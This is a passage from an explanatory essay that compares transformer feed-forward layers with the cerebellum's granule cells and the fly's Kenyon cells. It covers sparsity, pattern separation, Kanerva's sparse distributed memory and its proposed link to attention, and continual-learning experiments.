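*Connectivity biases* found that some types of projection neuron in the fly connect to Kenyon cells up to 15 times as often as others. The inputs to any one Kenyon cell still look random, as they would if each cell drew at random from a pool containing more of some types than others. Kenyon cells respond more to odours whose projection neurons have more connections, and flies generally learn more easily about odours that activate more Kenyon cells. The paper's interpretation is that this bias is a compromise that favours odours important for survival while leaving enough variety to learn about others.

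Different classes of Kenyon cells also sample their inputs differently. In *Biased connectivity shapes food odor categorization in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Chan, Kalle Kossio and Tavosanis (2026) found that the responses of αβ Kenyon cells, but not those of γ cells, separated food-related odours from other odours. Simulations indicated that biased input to the αβ cells largely accounts for this. The αβ cells therefore help to group odours by their meaning for the fly as well as to tell them apart. This makes them less like Marr's codons, which are arbitrary, and a little more like the keys in Geva and colleagues' upper layers, many of which responded to a topic.

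But evolution could have produced the bias in the wiring, so the bias is not evidence that a fly learned it. In that case, selection over many generations would have played part of the role that training plays for a transformer's keys, and each fly would still start with keys it did not have to learn.

### Learning at the inputs

Better evidence for learned keys comes from experiments that change the input synapses. Rudelt and colleagues describe a rule in the cerebellum in which the change at a synapse depends on calcium in the granule cell. Low levels leave the synapse unchanged, intermediate levels weaken it and high levels strengthen it. When researchers stimulated the faces of mice and rats, synapses from mossy fibres generally weakened, but they strengthened when a drug blocked inhibition. Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells, may therefore influence what granule cells learn to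 respond to as well as how many of them fire.

A similar rule seems to apply in the fly, where synapses onto γ Kenyon cells strengthen when the cell becomes active shortly after its input and weaken when the order is reversed. The effect requires a dopamine receptor, which suggests a link to reward and punishment. Training can also change how many cells respond. After flies formed a long-term memory of an odour paired with punishment, more Kenyon cells responded to that odour. After they learned to associate an odour with a reward, more of the junctions in the calyx responded to it.

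These findings show that neither circuit's keys are completely fixed, but they do not show that the keys are learned in the same way as a transformer's. In a transformer, the change to an active ReLU unit's key depends on gᵢ, the effect of the unit's activation on the loss. gᵢ depends on the unit's output weights and on everything later layers do with its output. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates gᵢ by working backwards from the error.

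The learning rules at biological inputs mostly use signals available at the synapse, such as the activity of the two cells, local inhibition and chemical signals of reward or attention. Kawato and colleagues conclude that backpropagation cannot be applied to the synapses from mossy fibres to granule cells. Local rules can make a cell more responsive to inputs that are strong, frequent or rewarded, but they have no known way to determine which change in the cell's key (its input weights) would correct a particular error by a Purkinje cell. Transformer training uses this kind of error information to adjust every key.

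## What width and sparsity do for pattern separation

A wide layer can make learning easier for the units that read from it, even if its keys are random and fixed. The theories that explain this concern linear readouts, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and, when classifying input patterns into two categories, compare the sum with a threshold. Albus modeled the Purkinje cell as a linear readout, and each output coordinate of a feed-forward layer is also a weighted sum of hidden units.

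### XOR with three hidden units

XOR ("exclusive or") is a task that no linear readout can do on its own. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the readout should be active when exactly one of them is 1. The readout has weights w₁ and w₂ and is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold t. It must be inactive for (0, 0), so t must be at least zero. It must be active for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both weights must be above t. But since t is at least zero, w₁ + w₂ is then also above t, and the readout is wrongly active for (1, 1).

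Three hidden units solve the problem: h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit is active only when both inputs are, like a granule cell with a codon of two fibres. Without ReLU it would compute x₁ + x₂ − 1, which the readout could already compute from x₁ and x₂. Width therefore helps only with a nonlinearity.

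More units allow a readout to separate more patterns. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear readout with N adjustable weights can usually classify up to about 2N randomly labeled patterns, provided the patterns have no special alignment. That is about 1,500 patterns for a readout of T5-Base's 768 input coordinates and about 6,100 for a readout of its 3,072 hidden units. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020) considers a layer with random keys that records only which k units have the largest sums. It proves that if the layer is wide enough, a linear function of this code can approximate any continuous function of the input.

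### How many active units do two inputs share?

When a readout learns about one input by changing the weights from the units that input activates, it also changes its response to any other input that activates some of the same units. Suppose each of N units is active with probability f, independently for each of two inputs. The expected number of units active for both is then N·f². Each input activates N·f units on average, so a fraction f of them are expected to be shared with the other input.

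| Layer | Units (N) | Active fraction (f) | Active units | Expected shared units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 3,072 | 2.7% | 83 | 2 |
| Cetin and colleagues' gated ReLU model | 5,632 | 16% | 911 | 147 |
| Kenyon cells, fruit fly | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 5 |

Halving the active fraction halves the number of active units but cuts the number of shared units to a quarter. In the fly model described earlier, blocking APL raised the active fraction from 10% to 20%. Among 2,000 Kenyon cells, this would increase the expected overlap from 20 cells to 80.

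Sparse codes overlap less than dense codes, but they also differ at fewer positions. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* gives the expected number of positions at which two random strings of N zeros and ones differ as 2Nc(1 − c), where c is the share of ones. The paper uses this formula to compare the wiring of different Kenyon cells, but it applies equally to activity. Two codes of 3,072 units differ at about 161 positions if 2.7% of the units are active and at 1,536 if half are. The low overlap of sparse codes is an advantage when the main concern, as it was for Marr, is that learning about one input will disturb what a readout has learned about another.

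The N·f² formula assumes that every unit is active equally often. If unit i is active for a share pᵢ of inputs, the expected overlap is the sum of the squared rates:

Σpᵢ² = N·f² + N·(variance of the rates)

The variance cannot be negative, so the expected overlap is at least N·f². In the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model, about 4.1% of the 32,768 units are active for a typical token, which would give an overlap of 55 units if all the rates were equal. But only about 4,360 units are ever active in a batch, at an average rate of 31%, so the overlap is at least 420 units. Two unrelated tokens therefore share nearly a third of their active units, compared with one in 25 if the rates were equal. In T5-Base, Li and colleagues found a few units that were active for around half of all tokens. Ten such units would add 2.5 to the expected overlap, more than the entire layer would contribute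 at equal rates.

Related inputs overlap even more. The next table gives the expected share of one input's active units that a second input also activates, for a layer with random Gaussian keys and the same threshold for every unit. Similarity is the dot product of two inputs of length one, so it is 0 for unrelated inputs and 1 for identical ones.

| Similarity of the inputs | Shared, if 50% of units are active | Shared, if 5% of units are active |
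|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 74% |

This is the pattern separation that Marr described, without his assumption that each cell samples a few fibres. Lowering the active fraction reduces the overlap between the sets of units activated by any two different inputs, but similar inputs still share far more than N·f² units.

### Random keys also separate noisy copies

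The last row of the table also shows a drawback. Two inputs with a similarity of 0.95 might be the same odour on two occasions, with slightly different receptor noise. A sparse random layer separates these too, because random keys respond to accidental differences just as they do to meaningful ones.

*Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) analyses this problem for inputs that form clusters. Each cluster represents one stimulus, and noise scatters individual inputs around its centre. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, by Mao and Ryali, summarises the model: each centre is a random string of zeros and ones, noise flips some of the digits, and each cluster is randomly given one of two labels. A linear readout of the expansion layer has to learn the labels.

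In *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky measures noise on a scale from 0, for exact copies, to 1, for unrelated patterns. A single random layer can raise the noise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the amplification grows as the code becomes sparser. Mao and Ryali explain that this happens because, when few units are active, each unit that switches on or off makes up a larger part of the code. But sparsity also reduces the excess overlap between the codes of different clusters. The readout therefore makes the fewest errors at an intermediate active fraction, with errors rising steeply below that fraction and slowly above it.

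A wider layer keeps improving the readout if the inputs are noise-free. With noisy inputs, extra width does not remove the noise, and the error levels off above zero however wide the layer becomes. Sompolinsky says this surprised the researchers, who had expected the error to approach zero.

The results change if the keys reflect the structure of the inputs. Babadi and Sompolinsky assigned a random sparse set of expansion units to each cluster. They then linked the cluster's centre to that set with a simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. With these keys, sparse codes suppressed noise instead of amplifying it, and the readout made very few errors even when the inputs were quite noisy. Mao and Ryali object that the rule needs to know the centre of every cluster, which is in some ways more detailed information than the labels.

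The difference between random and structured keys grows when layers are stacked. With random keys, each layer amplifies the noise from the one before, until the readout is no better than chance. With structured keys, the noise can increase in the first layer and still shrink to almost nothing after several more. This matters for the comparison with transformers, which stack many layers and learn all of their keys.

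Keys that store particular patterns also usually did better than random projection in simulations by Bae, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellum as a kernel machine*. Each of their model granule cells responded most strongly to one stored input and more weakly to inputs further away from it. They compared six ways of choosing which inputs to store, using a task with two categories, each made up of 2 to 25 clusters. Random projection came second, however, when the layer had only five cells and half of the input dimensions were irrelevant to the task. Bae and colleagues suggest that random keys may be a good choice for a circuit with little reliable information about what it will have to learn.

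### Dimension and the number of inputs per cell

Overlap compares two inputs at a time. Dimension describes how widely the activity of a whole layer varies across many inputs. A common definition is

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, or the variance of the activity along each of its main directions. If three units vary independently and equally, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, and d = 9/3 = 3. If they are 4, 1 and 1, then d = 36/18 = 2. If the three units always rise and fall together, only one eigenvalue is above zero and d = 1.

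Sompolinsky gives the example of projecting 100-dimensional inputs into a layer of 1,000 units. Adding a threshold spreads the activity from 100 dimensions into all 1,000, but about 100 directions retain more variance than the rest. If each of those 100 had five times the variance of each of the other 900, for instance, the layer's dimension d would be 576, well below its number of units.

In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used dimension to ask how many inputs a granule cell should have. They assumed that mossy fibres vary independently, that granule cells sample them at random, and that the total number of synapses is limited, so a circuit can have either many cells with few inputs each or fewer cells with more inputs. Cells with many inputs share more of them and so respond more alike, but cells with very few inputs can detect only simple combinations. The best number for the cerebellum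 was about four, which matches the anatomy. They also found that dense wiring becomes better if supervised learning can adjust the input synapses. Transformers are trained this way, so the theory gives no reason to expect a hidden unit to do better with four inputs than with 768.

Other work supports small numbers of inputs per cell for different reasons. In models by Billings and colleagues, networks with few connections per cell and a threshold that adjusts to overall activity could make codes sparse without losing information over the widest range of input activity. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports experiments that changed the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells in flies. When there were too many projection neurons for the Kenyon cells, each projection neuron made only 25% to 50% of its usual number of boutons,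 and the Kenyon cells kept their normal number of inputs. If each Kenyon cell had grown 20 claws instead of five, it would have received input from about 40% of the glomeruli, and different cells would have responded more similarly.

A Kenyon cell in the locust, however, receives input from about 400 of 800 projection neurons. According to *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, connecting each cell to half of the inputs makes the wiring of any two cells as different as possible. On average, two cells differ in 2Nc(1 − c) connections, where N is the number of inputs and c is the probability of connecting to each, and this is largest when c is one half. The calculation does not penalise extra synapses, which may be why its optimum has so many more of them. The best wiring therefore depends on what a theory holds fixed and what it maximises.

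### Smooth tasks favour denser codes

When labels are random, nothing about one pattern helps to predict the label of another. But in much of what the cerebellum does, similar inputs lead to similar results. For example, if an arm is in nearly the same position as before, the same command will move it to nearly the same place. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, extended the theory to such tasks and found that the best active fraction can be much higher than for random labels.

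In their model, the inputs depend on a few task variables, such as joint angles and speeds. The expansion layer consists of ReLU units with random keys and a common threshold, and raising the threshold lowers the fraction of active units. The weights of a linear readout are optimized on a set of examples, and the readout is then tested on new inputs.

In their first task, the classical one, the readout learned random categories for 1,000 random patterns and then had to recognise noisy versions of them. It did best with fewer than 10% of units active, whatever the number of patterns, the level of noise or the number of variables. The second task was to learn a continuous function of three variables from 30 examples and predict its value at new points. The best active fraction was much higher for functions that change slowly with the input than for functions that change quickly.

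To explain this, Xie and colleagues split the target function into components that vary slowly or quickly with the input, much as one can split a sound into low and high notes. The expected error on new inputs is

error = C₁ · Σ (cₖ / (C₂ + μₖ))²

where cₖ is the amount of component k in the target and μₖ measures how easily the layer learns that component. C₁ and C₂ are the same for every component. A dense layer has relatively large μ for slow components, and a sparse layer has relatively more for fast ones.

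In an invented example, a dense layer has μ = 9 for a slow component and 1 for a fast one, a sparse layer has 5 for both, and C₁ and C₂ are 1. If the target consists only of the slow component, with c = 1, the error is 0.01 for the dense layer and 0.03 for the sparse one. If it consists only of the fast component, the error is 0.25 for the dense layer and 0.03 for the sparse one. A higher dimension is therefore not always better, because the sparse layer represents neighbouring inputs as more distinct, which helps when their answers differ but wastes information when their answers are nearly the same.

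Xie and colleagues also modelled four tasks of real or realistic circuits.

| Circuit | Task | Best active fraction in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, two-jointed arm | Predict how far the hand will move in 0.2 seconds | Well above that for random categories |
| Fruit fly mushroom body | Sort odours into attractive and aversive | Below 10% |
| Electric fish, a structure like the cerebellum | Cancel the signal from the fish's own electric discharge | Fairly high, with little gain beyond the level estimated from recordings |
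| Cerebellum, eye reflex | Match eye movements to head movements | A wide range works, including low fractions |

The theory offers another explanation, besides the slow calcium signal, for the dense granule cell activity in some imaging studies. If the animals were moving, the activity may have been dense because the task was smooth. The theory also fits the APL experiment in flies and a similar one in mice that Xie and colleagues cite, in which blocking inhibition from Golgi cells made granule cell activity denser and impaired the learning of a timed blink. Both experiments made a sparse code denser, so neither tests the theory's more distinctive prediction that making a dense code sparser should impair smooth movement.

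The results largely hold with more realistic wiring. A model with four excitatory inputs per granule cell, plus general inhibition, performed almost as well as one with a full set of random weights, as long as each mossy fibre carried a mixture of task variables. Performance fell sharply when each fibre carried only one variable, because many granule cells then received nearly the same information. The model still reduces Golgi cells to a shared threshold and assumes the best possible linear readout. The formula also assumes an infinitely wide expansion layer.

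In Xie and colleagues' model, a layer with 95% of its units active generally performs about as well as one with 5% active. They assume that brains use the sparser version because activity uses energy. The computation in the model therefore does not by itself explain why most units should be silent.

### Effective rank in larger models

If transformers used width and sparsity the way a random expansion does, layers with fewer active units should have a higher dimension relative to their width. Szatkowski and colleagues measured a related quantity, effective rank, in Gemma and Llama models. Effective rank is based on the entropy of the spectrum instead of squared eigenvalues, but like d it ranges from one, when all variation lies along one direction, to the number of units, when the variation is spread evenly across directions.

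They recorded the models' activations on WinoGrande, a collection of pronoun puzzles, and divided each effective rank by the width of the layer. This ratio consistently fell as the models grew. Larger models also tended to tolerate more zeros, so they were functionally sparser but had a lower relative dimension. Szatkowski and colleagues interpret the low ranks as redundancy.

This is the opposite of what the theory of random expansion suggests, but model size changes many things besides sparsity, and sentences from a single benchmark may vary less than the text a model normally processes. The hidden layer of the largest Gemma model is also about three times as wide as that of the smallest, so the effective rank may have risen while the ratio fell. The activations inside the gate had about the same effective rank as the hidden activations although they tolerated fewer zeros, which suggests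 that rank and functional sparsity are only weakly related. Still, the result makes it unlikely that training spreads activity over as many dimensions as the width allows.

A more direct test would compare the sets of units that are active for different inputs. Szatkowski and colleagues made a similar comparison in LLaDA-8B, a model that writes a whole passage at once and revises it in many steps. They measured the overlap between two successive steps as the number of hidden units active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. The overlap was very high in the earliest layers, fell steadily until about four-fifths of the way through the network and then rose slightly. Later layers thus gave more distinct codes to successive versions of the same text. But the inputs to those layers may already have been more distinct, so the feed-forward layers may not have separated them.

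### A cap of 128 active units

The vision transformer that Li and colleagues limited to 128 active units per layer is a better test, because they kept the rest of the architecture the same. The cap is 4.2% of the layer, compared with about 6.3% active in an ordinary ViT-B/16, so it made the code moderately sparser. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. If extra separation helped or hurt the task much, accuracy should have changed.

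The cap did raise accuracy on noisy images, by nearly three percentage points. In Babadi and Sompolinsky's theory, a sparser code amplifies noise if the keys are random but can suppress it if the keys reflect the structure of the inputs. The vision transformer behaved like the second case, which makes sense because training had shaped its keys. It is also possible that the cap simply removes weak activations that are mostly noise.

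The largest gain, of more than five percentage points, came when 80% of the training labels were wrong. Sparse codes could explain this by reducing interference, since learning a wrong label for one image changes the weights of fewer units that other images use. But pattern separation should also make it easier to memorise the wrong labels, which would lower accuracy. The cap may instead have helped by limiting how much the network could memorise. Measuring how well both versions fitted the wrong labels would help decide between these explanations. Li and colleagues also report that a cap improves calibration, meaning the model's confidence better matches how often it is right, but none of the three theories of expansion addresses this.

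### What the residual stream changes

A Purkinje cell receives nearly all its information about the mossy fibres through granule cells. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the feed-forward layer's input alongside its output, so later layers can read both. In the XOR example, two of the three hidden units only copy x₁ and x₂ so that the readout can use them. If the readout could also read x₁ and x₂ from a residual stream, the layer would need only the third unit, which detects their combination.

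A feed-forward layer therefore does not have to preserve information. Billings and colleagues looked for codes that are sparse without losing information, which makes sense for granule cells. In a transformer, hidden units can stay inactive for anything the residual stream already represents well. This could allow the layer to be sparser than a granule cell layer with the same task, though it does not explain why so many SwiGLU models are dense.

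Most theories of expansion consider one readout with one task, but each feed-forward layer has hundreds or thousands of output coordinates (768 in T5-Base), all using the same hidden units for the same token. Some of what they compute may vary smoothly with the input and some may change abruptly, so one active fraction may not be best for all of them. Neighbouring Purkinje cells also share granule cells, but different regions of the cerebellum have their own and could use different active fractions.

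Trained keys are probably the most important difference. Random keys contain no information about which differences between inputs matter, so they have to separate inputs in every direction. Without changing the active fraction, backpropagation can move two inputs apart if they need different continuations and bring them together if they don't. The formulas for random keys are therefore best treated as a baseline for comparison with a trained layer.

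### Is next-token prediction a smooth task?

Predicting the next token requires both separation and generalisation, often in the same sentence. Replacing "cat" with "dog" in "The cat sat on the" hardly changes what is likely to follow, so a model should treat the two contexts alike. This resembles the smooth functions for which Xie and colleagues found denser codes to be better. Replacing "France" with "Finland" in "The capital of France is" changes the answer, and no general rule connects a country's name to its capital's. This is closer to random categories, for which sparse codes are better.

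Xie and colleagues suggest that a brain region might adjust its active fraction from moment to moment to suit its task. If transformers did the same, tokens that call for arbitrary facts should activate few units. But in Cetin and colleagues' penalised model, more units were active for "Vermont" than for fragments of web addresses. The number of active units seems to increase with how much information the layer has to add, a factor the theory does not include.

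The task doesn't seem to determine the average active fraction either. On the same kind of text, Luo and colleagues' SiLU models used roughly five to seven times as many units as their ReLU models. If next-token prediction had one best active fraction that training could find, the two groups should have ended up closer together. This may be because the active fraction matters less when there is plenty of data. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, it affected smooth tasks most when the readout had few examples to learn from, and language models learn from billions or trillions of tokens.

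## Sparse distributed memory as a link between cerebellum and transformer

A wide layer with random, fixed keys can also store patterns and retrieve them from imperfect cues. Pentti Kanerva of NASA's Ames Research Center worked out how in his 1988 book *Sparse distributed memory*. Researchers have since matched his design to the cerebellum and to the attention and feed-forward layers of transformers.

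### Writing and reading

Kanerva's memory handles patterns of n zeros and ones. It has many storage locations, each with a fixed, random n-bit address. To store an item, the memory adds it to every location whose address differs from the item's own address in at most d positions. To read, it adds up the contents of every location whose address differs from the query in at most d positions.

Suppose there are six locations with six-bit addresses, and d is 2. Item A has the address 111100 and the content 101, and item B has the address 110011 and the content 011. Each 1 in the content adds one to a counter and each 0 subtracts one, so A adds (1, −1, 1) to the counters at each nearby location and B adds (−1, 1, 1).

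| Location | Distance from A | Distance from B | Contents after both writes | Distance from query 111101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 1 | 3 | (1, −1, 1) | 2 |
| 101100 | 1 | 5 | (1, −1, 1) | 2 |
| 110110 | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 3 |
| 010011 | 5 | 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 110001 | 3 | 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| 001010 | 4 | 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 5 |

The query 111101 is A's address with the last bit wrong. Three locations are within a distance of 2 of the query, and their contents add up to (1, −1, 3). Turning positive totals into 1 and negative ones into 0 gives 101, which is A's content. One of the three locations holds B, but A contributes more to the totals because the query is closer to A's address and so shares more locations with A than with B.

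The third location holds a blend of both items. Researchers also call this a superposition, but it mixes stored contents rather than features in a vector.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) uses standard settings for comparison, with 1,000-bit patterns and a million memory locations, an expansion ratio of 1,000. With d at 451, a query activates about 1,070 locations, or 0.1%. The word "sparse" in the memory's name refers to the million addresses being a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, rather than to the small share of locations activated.

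### Locations as granule cells

| Part of the memory | Cerebellum | Mushroom body |
|---|---|---|
| Query, or address of a new item | Mossy fibre activity | Projection neuron activity |
| Location and its fixed address | Granule cell and its inputs | Kenyon cell and its inputs |
| Contents of a location | Its synapses onto Purkinje cells | Its synapses onto output neurons |
| Signal that writes the content | Climbing fibres | Dopamine neurons |
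| Total for one position of the content | Purkinje cell | Output neuron |

In sparse distributed memory, writing must change each number in an active location separately, and this is the hardest requirement for a brain to meet. The cerebellum's wiring allows it because each climbing fibre changes only the active synapses on its own Purkinje cell, so it can write one position of the stored content.

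The way sparse distributed memory reads addresses fits the cerebellum less well. A location has to compare its whole address with the input, whereas a granule cell has only about four inputs. Louis Jaeckel proposed a variant in 1989 in which each location checks only a few bits. The original design also needs negative input weights for the zeros in an address, but mossy fibres only excite granule cells. Bricken and Pehlevan add that the model does not explain how Purkinje cells store time intervals. The model also predicts sparse granule cell activity, which imaging studies have put in doubt.

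### From shared locations to softmax

An attention layer compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token in the context, and returns a weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. A softmax sets the weights, so each is proportional to exp(β × match), where match is the similarity between query and key, and a larger β puts more of the weight on the best match.

Bricken and Pehlevan found that Kanerva's memory produces nearly the same weights without calculating an exponential. A stored item's influence on the result depends on how many locations it shares with the query. The table gives the expected number of shared locations in the standard settings.

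| Distance between query and item | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared locations | 1,072 | 477 | 286 | 174 | 103 | 32 | 7.6 | 1.1 |

Between distances of 50 and 200, every further 50 bits remove about 40% of the shared locations, which is exponential decay. The number falls faster than that below 50 and above 200. Over the middle range, then,

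shared locations ≈ c₁ × exp(−c₂ × distance)

with c₂ at about 0.01. The next step replaces binary strings with vectors of length one. If s is the dot product of query and key, the corresponding distance is (n/2)(1 − s), which is 0 for identical vectors and n/2 for unrelated ones. Substituting this gives

shared locations ≈ c₃ × exp(βs), where β = c₂n/2

or about 5 in this example. Dividing each item's number by the total for all items removes c₃ and leaves a softmax.

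The argument requires queries and keys of length one, which standard attention does not enforce, although the normalisation step in transformers has a similar effect. It also requires a radius d that suits β. The exponential approximation fails for distant items, because two neighbourhoods do not overlap once their centres are more than 2d apart. Bricken and Pehlevan reply that such items have almost no weight in either system. They describe their mathematical derivation of the exponential as only moderately successful, so the claim rests largely on numerical comparisons. In simulations of retrieval from noisy queries, the memory and its softmax version agreed closely in most cases.

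The number of locations is a bigger problem for the link to the brain. Attention typically uses 64-dimensional vectors, and the match assumes a location at every one of the 2⁶⁴ possible addresses. That is about 370 million times the number of granule cells in a human cerebellum, and Bricken and Pehlevan call it biologically implausible. When they simulated 100,000 locations with random addresses, the memory could correct noisy queries at only one of the six radii they tried.

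### Do trained models use suitable values of β?

Bricken and Pehlevan calculated the best radius for three goals, assuming 64 dimensions and 1,024 random patterns. It was 5 for storing as many items as possible, 11 for retrieving items reliably from exact queries and 15 for tolerating noisy queries. A smaller radius corresponds to a larger β. They then compared these values with trained models.

The cleanest data came from translation models that scale queries and keys to length one and learn β during training. The learned values were between 10 and 25, within the range that the three goals imply. GPT-2 has a fixed β and vectors of varying length, so Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer its effective β. They ran eight texts through the 117-million- and 774-million-parameter versions and recorded the largest softmax input in each attention head. The values ranged from 3 to 71, but nearly all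 were between 3 and 12. They regard these as lower bounds, because such a small sample of text may not include a token that matches a query perfectly.

This test is lenient because many values of β match the memory at some radius. The three reference values also assume random patterns, but the keys in a trained model are not random. The results show that GPT-2's attention is compatible with such a memory, but a model that had learned moderately focused attention for any other reason would also pass.

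The theory also implies that scaling queries and keys to length one should help transformers. Other researchers had already tried this and found modest improvements. When Bricken and Pehlevan scaled GPT-2's value vectors in the same way, its training performance barely changed.

### Attention stores tokens, feed-forward layers store weights

The 2021 result links the cerebellum to attention, not to the feed-forward layer. The items in attention's memory are the tokens in the current context. The model computes their keys and values anew for each text and does not store them in its weights. A Purkinje cell's synapses, by contrast, store the lasting effects of learning, as a feed-forward layer's weights do.

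Attention also has no counterpart to granule cells. The derivation replaces the locations with a formula for how many of them two neighbourhoods share, so the calculation no longer includes the expansion layer. Even if attention matched Kanerva's memory perfectly, the match would not explain why few hidden units are active.

Bricken and Pehlevan extend their reading to feed-forward layers. They cite a 2019 study in which Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed these layers and gave attention extra keys and values that stayed the same for every text. The altered model performed about as well. This shows that a permanent attention-like memory can replace a feed-forward layer, but the replacement used softmax, which a feed-forward layer lacks. In this reading a hidden unit is a stored item, so it does not correspond to a granule cell, which is a location that holds parts of many items.

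Kanerva had already made that second comparison in his 1992 report *Sparse distributed memory and related models*. It describes the memory as a neural network with far more hidden units than inputs or outputs and two weight matrices, one fixed and possibly random, the other adjustable. The addresses are then the hidden units' keys, and the contents are their values.

*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) develops this version and describes the advantages of each kind of layer. Attention keeps items separate, so it retrieves them more accurately, but only from within the context. A feed-forward layer blends items, which adds noise but lets it store patterns from all of training, and the blends may act as useful prototypes.

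### Turning a feed-forward network into the memory

Fixed random addresses work badly on real data such as images, which occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, so most random addresses are far from all of them. Bricken and colleagues therefore let training adjust the addresses and added a Top-k rule, which keeps only the k most active hidden units on. They compare this rule to inhibition by Golgi cells. Their version also subtracts the (k+1)th-highest activation from the units that remain. With k = 2, activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.

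They tested the network on continual learning, in which a network must learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. The main benchmark, Split CIFAR-10, divides ten image categories into five pairs. The network trained on each pair in turn, for 2,000 passes through the data, and then had to sort images into all ten categories. It had a single hidden layer and took as input 256 numbers that a separate, frozen network had extracted from each image. Both networks had previously trained on a larger image collection.

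An ordinary ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units scored 21%, barely above the 20% expected from a network that retained only the last pair. The modified network scored 71% with ten units active at a time, or 0.1% of the layer.

The next table compares it with other methods at the same width. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and memory aware synapses (MAS) penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Yang Shen and colleagues published the FlyModel, a simulation of the mushroom body, in 2021. Its keys are random and fixed. Bricken and colleagues point out that it is a version of Kanerva's memory, although its creators did not present it as one.

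| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified network | 71% | 43% | 53% | 52% |
| EWC | 65% | 16% | 67% | 72% |
| MAS | 67% | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Modified network with EWC | 86% | 51% | 86% | 72% |
| FlyModel | 82% | 58% | 91% | 76% |
| Learning all categories at once | 93% | 72% | 99% | 90% (1,000 units) |

The modified network did better than EWC on the two CIFAR datasets but worse on the other two. With 1,000 units and only one active at a time, it did better than EWC on those two as well. The FlyModel did better than the modified network on all four, so learned keys were not an advantage here. However, the FlyModel trained on each task for a single pass, which gives less opportunity to forget.

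### Sparsity was not enough

Bricken and colleagues also removed their changes one at a time, testing on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network that had 1,000 hidden units, ten of them active. The network with all the changes scored 63%.

| Feature of the modified network | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and keys have length one | No scaling | 20% |
| Hidden units have no added constant | Constant allowed | 20% |
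| Outputs have no added constant | Constant allowed | 20% |
| Training uses no momentum | Momentum; Adam; RMSProp | 54%; 23%; 20% |
| k falls gradually from all units to ten | No gradual fall | 35% |
| Top-k subtracts the next-highest activation | No subtraction | 38% |
| All weights are zero or positive | Negative weights allowed | 57% |

Several of the components are clearly essential, but their conclusion that every component is necessary is too strong for the last row, where the loss is six percentage points. An otherwise ordinary network with Top-k scored only 29%, so a low active fraction by itself did little to prevent forgetting.

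A few units with long keys or large constants won the competition for nearly every input, so each new task overwrote the same units. Scaling the keys and removing the constants spreads activity over the layer, so a new task changes only a small group of units. This fits the calculation that two inputs share more active units when firing rates differ between units, even if the average active fraction stays the same.

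Optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, cause a different problem because they base each update partly on earlier gradients. They can keep changing a unit after it stops being active, or change it too much when it becomes active again. Lowering k gradually gives every unit a chance to learn before competition begins. This imitates the way the neurotransmitter GABA excites young neurons but inhibits mature ones.

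With smaller values of k, the network generally remembered old tasks better but did worse in ordinary training. When Bricken and colleagues trained the layer together with the image network that feeds it, 250 active units were enough to match a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, but on the larger image collection even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were not enough. Many units also stopped activating altogether, probably because the inputs to the layer kept changing as the earlier layers learned. In a transformer, the inputs to every feed-forward layer after the first also change as earlier feed-forward layers learn, so the method would not transfer easily.

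### Assumptions that a trained layer breaks

An ordinary feed-forward layer lacks most of the features of Kanerva's memory that Bricken and colleagues had to add. Its keys are learned, vary in length and contain negative weights. The number of active units is not fixed. Some models add constants to the weighted sums, although others, such as Google's PaLM, do not. The layer has about four hidden units per input, compared with a thousand locations per input bit in the standard memory.

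In sparse distributed memory, a location is either within the radius or outside it. A ReLU unit has a similar boundary, but its activation also varies in strength. This difference matters little, because Bricken and colleagues calculated that weighting locations by their closeness hardly changes the influence of each stored item. SwiGLU departs more seriously from the model, because nearly all its units are active and the layer has no clear neighbourhood to read from.

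The way training changes the values is closer to Kanerva's rule. For plain gradient descent, the change to a unit's value after one example is

change in vᵢ = −η × aᵢ × (gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output)

where η is the step size and aᵢ is the unit's activation. An inactive ReLU unit has aᵢ = 0 and keeps its value, just as a location outside the radius keeps its contents. But the memory adds the item itself, whereas gradient descent adds a correction that depends on the current error. Bricken and colleagues argue that the error is also the more realistic signal for the cerebellum. The match is weaker in practice, because developers usually train language models with Adam, which can also change inactive units.

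### A real correspondence or a flexible model?

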